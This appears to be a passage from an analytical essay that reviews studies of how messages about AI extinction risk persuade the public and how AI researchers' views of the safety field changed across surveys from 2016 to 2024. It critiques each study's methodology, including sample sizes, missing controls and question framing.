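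The most useful result is that, of the 15 people who knew only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, for an average rise of 12 points. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been more impressed by some of the objections, such as the idea that chatbots understand human values because they learn from human writing. That is possible, but two people are very little evidence. The survey also asked about familiarity only after the event, when people who had just learned a lot might have decided that they had known little before.

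The evening can't show what Soares himself contributed, because he was the only speaker. The event was also too small for a useful comparison with a second speaker, since two groups of about 45 people would reliably reveal only differences of about 27 points or more.

### What kind of message works

*Effective AI Outreach* describes a pilot study in which Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, tested four short texts. The first reported that experts were worried, citing the philosopher Toby Ord, a survey of AI researchers, and the 2023 pause letter and its famous signatories, including Musk. The second explained how a machine might take its goals too literally and seek resources to achieve them. The third was an analogy about superintelligence, and the fourth was a story in which people gradually lose control. Each of the 100 participants read one text for about three minutes.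 Across all four texts, 79% said they had become more concerned about catastrophe, and about as many said they had become more supportive of regulation.

Wilson calls this definitive evidence that short texts can change opinion, but the study had no control group and didn't measure what participants thought beforehand. Instead, the participants, including twenty of Wilson's friends and relatives, had to judge how much more worried they were just after reading something obviously meant to worry them.

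The comparison between the texts is more relevant to the messenger, since the text about experts relied on who was worried and the others on why. The story had the largest average effect on concern and the literal-minded machine the smallest, with the text about experts in between. But differences this large would appear by chance about 18% of the time if all four texts worked equally well. With 25 readers per text, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 35 points or more between two texts. The story's success fits a test described in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, in which the most compelling text was about an identifiable victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. Wilson had also found in conversation that "experts are concerned so you should be too" worked on some people and less well on others.

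*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) challenges the field's usual message more strongly. It argues that warnings of extinction will not build a movement, for three psychological reasons. People defend themselves against reminders of their own death, often by dismissing the message. They underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast of rapidly improving AI sounds unrealistic. (Something that doubles every month grows more than 4,000-fold in a year, which few people would guess.) They also engage more with dangers they can connect to their own lives, which is hard to do with an AI takeover because nobody has lived through one.

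To test this, Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans to compare 18 messages, three for each of six themes. Each question showed four messages, and people picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs did best overall, followed by those about children, and existential risk came last. Existential risk came fourth among people aged 18 to 24, however, so the researchers exaggerate their results when they say it came last in every demographic group.

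Since every participant judged many messages, the ranking is fairly precise. But a forced choice shows only which message people prefer, and all six themes could be persuasive or useless. People are also poor judges of what would make them act. In March 2026 Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, gave 3,467 adults in Britain material about different harms from AI, measured their willingness to act, and gave them a chance to sign a real petition for AI regulation. More than a quarter signed, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. Environmental harm scored 100 on the researchers' index, jobs 58 and extinction 14.

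Extinction mobilised people least in both studies, but jobs was the best theme in America and a mediocre one in Britain. Some of the British differences may be due to chance. Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab's funding plan, proposed eight groups. If the study kept to that number, each group had about 430 people, only enough to detect differences of nine or ten points or more. Both studies varied the harm but not the speaker, so neither shows whether people would have responded better to a warning about extinction from someone they admired.

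One apparent counterexample to Trippenbach and colleagues is *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that increased public concern about a danger nobody had lived through either. They reply that Hiroshima and Nagasaki had made nuclear weapons seem real to people, and that millions of viewers remembered bombed cities. This is a good answer, but it implies that extinction messages may be weak only temporarily. If people need a concrete example before they take a danger seriously, an AI disaster or near miss could supply one.

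Their argument also applies more to recruiting a mass movement than to persuading people willing to listen for an hour. The newcomers at Harvard heard about extinction from a man whose book title Trippenbach and colleagues think likely to trigger psychological defences, and none became less worried. ControlAI's small staff likewise won over more than a hundred British politicians in private briefings about extinction. People who read a single line in an online survey have no time to get past their first reaction.

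### Warnings from executives and a real incident

The best available evidence on how conservatives and liberals react to different warnings is the research firm Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), which reports on focus groups held in July and August 2026. Researchers played messages about AI risk to conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show how they felt about each part. The first script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

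Conservatives may have suspected the executives' motives. In Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026), former technology executive Steve Dowling said of such warnings, "It's part fundraising, it's part justifying their existence". The article also considers whether the executives are simply being honest. Engagious did not test whether conservatives would have believed the same warning from a general or a pastor, so the problem could have been the argument from authority rather than these three men.

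For the second round, the researchers replaced the executives with the story of the July attack on Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the story had a "sizable persuasive effect" and made future catastrophe seem plausible to people who might otherwise have dismissed it as fearmongering. The result fits Trippenbach and colleagues' reasoning about concrete examples, although they had concluded that campaigners should lead with jobs and children.

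The two rounds were not a controlled comparison, because different groups took part weeks apart and the researchers had also changed other parts of the script. For example, they replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that it is dehumanising. Engagious does not give the number of participants, and focus groups are usually far too small to measure an effect. A proper test would randomly assign people to hear the executives' warning, the story of the attack, or both.

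Participants in the first round also supported six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reporting and an emergency off switch. Campaigners who want these rules may therefore not need a famous person to persuade the public that AI could end humanity. The six did not include a ban on superintelligence, which is much harder to justify to someone who doesn't believe in the danger.

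## The field's reputation among AI researchers

AI researchers doubted the field before most other people had heard of it. In 2009 a panel convened by their professional society associated its ideas with science fiction, and eminent computer scientists were prominent in the ridicule of 2015 and 2016. The best record of how researchers' opinions have changed since then is a series of four surveys by AI Impacts, an organisation that is itself part of the field. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains that the surveys go to people who have published at leading AI venues and ask almost identical questions each time. They measure reputation only indirectly, because a researcher can believe that the danger is real and still think badly of the people who study it.

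### Four surveys, 2016 to 2024

AI Impacts published its latest survey results in September 2026, but the respondents answered in December 2024, before the incidents of summer 2026. The survey's figures come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio.

| When researchers answered | Respondents | Response rate | Median chance of the worst outcome | Want more safety research | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence by |
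|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | about 20% | 5% | about half | 2061 |
| June–August 2022 | 738 | about 17% | 5% | about 70% | 2060 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | about 70% | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 10% (direct question) | 72% | 2042 |

AI Impacts has asked researchers about the worst outcome in two ways. In the older question, which Grace (2023) describes, they divide 100% among five possible long-term effects of high-level machine intelligence, from "extremely good", such as rapid growth in human flourishing, to "extremely bad", such as human extinction. The median respondent put 5% on "extremely bad" in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

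The more direct question is how likely AI is to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". By 2023 it had three versions, one limited to the next hundred years, and each respondent received one at random. On the general version, the median answer rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in December 2024.

That doubling probably exaggerates the change, since a few people in the middle can make a median jump, as they did at Soares's Harvard talk. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents in 2023 gave the worst outcomes at least a 10% chance, depending on the question. In December 2024 the share was 51% across the three direct versions of the question, no higher than the top of the earlier range.

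The question about safety research covers research aimed at minimising risks from AI systems, which is much broader than the alignment problem, so someone who worries only about deepfakes could want more of it. In the latest survey, 83% thought the use of AI to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% thought so of a powerful AI with badly set goals. TIME's *Katja Grace*, a profile of the researcher who leads the surveys, reports that AI researchers "all agree" on the need to prioritise safety research. This overstates their agreement, since more than a quarter of them did not ask for more of it in 2024.

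AI researchers also disagreed about how fast the technology should develop. When AI Impacts asked which pace would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. Opinion may have shifted since. The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in early October 2026, and nearly 40% wanted the most advanced development to slow down, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping it. This may be the same poll, with a figure that also counts those who wanted a halt. The Cybernews poll has a margin of error of about ten points, and the researchers answered it weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation, which may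 have affected their answers.

AI Impacts thinks its latest sample includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less. Palisade Research, a non-profit in the field, has interviewed some of these researchers. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more, a risk he called absurdly high. But Palisade has published only twelve interviews, it found the participants through its own contacts, and members of safety teams are overrepresented.

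### Does the question create the worry?

Five social scientists at University College London think AI Impacts' surveys reveal little about what AI researchers believe. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object that an organisation focused on existential risk asked researchers to estimate the probability of human extinction, as though expertise in AI gave them privileged knowledge of the future. Researchers who thought this was the wrong question had no way to say so, and a single median hides how uncertain and divided the respondents are.

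In June and July 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues asked AI researchers an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted the 3,718 answers into about fifty categories. Only 3% of the answers concerned existential risk, compared with 11% for malicious use, 9% for misinformation and 5% for hype. They concluded that AI researchers see AI as a fairly normal technology and that public debate exaggerates how much researchers fear extinction.

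The 3% for existential risk depends on how the answers were sorted. "Alignment and control" (4%), "advanced AI" (2%) and "disempowerment" (1%) were separate categories, and a researcher who feared losing control of a superintelligence could have landed in any of these. Together with existential risk, they make up at most about 10% of the answers, since some answers fell into more than one category. That is about as large as malicious use, the biggest single category. Combining related categories would raise the figures for other worries too, and nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned some kind of bad or careless use.

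People can also take a risk seriously without it being their greatest worry. A homeowner may worry most about the mortgage and still insure the house against fire. Similarly, a researcher could name misinformation as their greatest worry to O'Donovan and colleagues and tell AI Impacts that extinction had a 10% chance, without contradiction. The 3% is good evidence that extinction is rarely what researchers think of first, but not that they dismiss it.

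Other critics suspect that survey respondents don't represent the field. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that researchers who don't care about the risk may never have opened the survey. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", that respondents were paid, and that 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Only about 10% said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought little or very little about that impact gave the same median estimate of the risk, 5%, as everyone else.

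Grace also compares her 15% response rate in 2023 with 4% for the London survey. The London organisers report 7.6% because they count everyone who started the questionnaire. The 4% figure matches the 4,260 responses they analysed out of 99,516 invitations. AI Impacts' rate has since fallen to 10%, narrowing its lead.

Her reply mostly answers the suspicion that worried activists produced the result, but it is less effective against the complaint about framing. AI Impacts varies the wording but always asks for the probability of something like extinction. People who had barely considered the subject gave the same 5% as everyone else, which may even help the critics, because it suggests that some respondents picked a small round number to answer a question they had never asked themselves.

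Researchers' answers about timing depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2023, researchers who were asked to name the year when high-level machine intelligence would have an even chance of existing put it 17 years away, while those asked to give probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts instead rated 24 risks over several rounds. They gave 18 of these risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophe by 2030, but a catastrophe could mean $100 billion in losses, which is far short of extinction.

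The changes from year to year are therefore more reliable than the level in any one year, because a biased question should bias the answers in about the same way each time. The comparison isn't perfect, because AI Impacts expanded its survey from two venues to six in 2023, but authors from the new venues held similar opinions to those from the original two.

The researchers' estimates have also spread beyond the survey. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, headlines in January 2024 said that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity, although half of them had given 5% or less. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put AI Impacts' question to 241 language models. Kauk thinks the models' answers probably reflect expert polls in their training data, so their agreement with the researchers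 doesn't independently confirm the researchers' estimates.

### What it was like to work on the subject

David Krueger joined deep learning research early in its boom and says he has argued with colleagues about existential risk ever since. He recalls that Stuart Russell began speaking about the danger in 2013, before Hawking did. Russell was a leading figure in AI as a whole, but his warning did not persuade the deep learning researchers around Krueger, who dismissed him as a representative of an older kind of AI.

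By 2016 politeness had replaced most of the open mockery. When Krueger told people at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, they called it cool and explained their own work on computer vision. If he asked whether the danger worried them, they said not really and changed the subject. He felt as if they thought he was in a cult. He describes social harm, not the loss of a job or grant, but indifference can also discourage a student who is choosing a research topic.

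Krueger had expected his colleagues to be alarmed once they stopped laughing. Instead, they accepted the subject as a speculative idea that someone could study, but didn't think it mattered to their own work. Some also began to see it as a distraction from harms AI was already causing. A decade later, the press was asking for his opinion. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes him as the chief executive of Evitable, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from AI.

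Some people who worked in AI during those years remained unconvinced. In *Will AI really lead to human extinction?*, Kohout (2026) draws on years of building and researching AI and attributes that September's headlines to the ideology of the technology industry. This is an account of where the belief comes from, and the belief could still be correct even if it spread through an ideology.

Some sceptics explained their views anonymously to O'Donovan and colleagues. One did not fear a rogue superintelligence like HAL 9000 or Skynet, the murderous computers of *2001: A Space Odyssey* and the *Terminator* films, but worried about people using much stupider AI for their own benefit. Another complained that people either overhype AI or treat it as evil, "as if we lived in a sci-fi movie". A third had no worries, saying AI is "just a software". The first two referred to films when describing the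 view they rejected, and Musk's talk of a demon had encouraged much the same image.

### Staying away from the name

A poor public image can keep researchers out of a subject or lead them to call it something else. The mild wording of the 2015 open letter and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, for example, attracted researchers who would probably have avoided a paper about extinction.

Grace knows of a few researchers who refused to take part in her survey because of their opinions. A tiny informal poll suggested that such people might make up around 10% of those who did not respond, but she doubts that there are so many.

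People in the leading companies have a different reason for caution. Coxon wrote that executives choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" while admitting fear in private, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans and Explain Their*. If he is right, fear of looking foolish still affected what insiders said in public in 2026, three years after the extinction statement was supposed to make fear of AI respectable.

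Nobody seems to have counted the students who considered alignment research but chose another subject because of its reputation. Celebrities could have driven some of them away by associating the subject with demons and killer robots. Krueger remembers that most of his colleagues thought advanced AI was too far off to matter, which suggests a more ordinary obstacle that renaming the field would not have removed.

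### Four explanations for the change

Celebrities, respected insiders, technical papers and language models could each have raised the field's standing. Each would have done so at a different time, so the surveys can help to show which of them mattered.

If famous outsiders had changed researchers' opinions, the change should have come soon after 2014, when Hawking and Musk spoke out, with little further change until other celebrities joined in. AI Impacts did not run its survey before 2014, so we can't directly compare answers from before and after. But the most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's smaller survey already took the danger fairly seriously before Hawking's article. The largest measured rise in support for safety research came between 2016 and 2022, when the main new celebrity to speak up was Kissinger, whose views influenced few AI researchers.

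Eminent AI researchers should have been more persuasive than outsiders. Krueger recalls that Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the three most celebrated deep learning researchers, all played down the danger when he started out. By about 2016, Bengio accepted that a few people might usefully study it, though he thought other problems were more pressing. The decisive change came in May 2023, when Hinton left Google and told the New York Times that he no longer thought machines were 30 to 50 years or more from surpassing people. He and Bengio signed the extinction statement at the end of that month.

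These events fall between the surveys of summer 2022 and October 2023, and the respondents were the people who admired the two men. Yet in both surveys the median probability given to the worst outcome was 5%, and about 70% wanted more safety research. A change of mind can take longer than five months to influence colleagues, so it may have contributed to the higher median of December 2024, but language models had also improved a great deal by then.

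Technical work should have had a slower effect. Around 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared and a top machine learning conference held its first workshop on AI safety. From then on, researchers who kept finding safety papers at their own conferences would gradually come to see safety as a normal subject and want more research on it, without necessarily raising their estimates of extinction. This is what happened between 2016 and 2022. But biased algorithms and deepfakes also became prominent in those years, and AI Impacts' question includes research on them as safety research. The conferences also grew quickly, so newcomers with different opinions may account for part of the rise in support for safety research.

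Capable language models would be expected to change opinion suddenly after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, especially about how soon powerful AI would arrive, and opinion on timing did change suddenly. The expected date of high-level machine intelligence moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen years between 2022 and 2023. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points to a likely reason: ChatGPT and GPT-4 did things within months that experts in a recent survey had expected to take years.

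Estimates of the chance of extinction did not change at the same time, but the danger could still become more urgent. Someone who gives superintelligence a 5% chance of ending humanity can decide that it will come in 2047 instead of 2060 without changing the 5%. This greater urgency would have removed the obstacle that Krueger kept meeting. He thinks language models showed colleagues that the field's problems had practical importance, after years of argument had failed to convince them.

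Judging by the survey dates, therefore, technical work best explains the growth in support for safety research, and language models best explain why researchers suddenly felt that powerful AI was near. The influence of celebrities explains neither change well, although Musk's 2015 grants paid for some of the early technical work. The influence of Hinton and Bengio is hard to separate from that of language models, because both men were reacting to the models. Bengio later said that researchers had expected AI to take decades or centuries, but that "it might be just in a few years". LeCun saw the same progress and remained unconvinced, so the technology did not settle the argument even among three of the researchers who had done most to make it possible.
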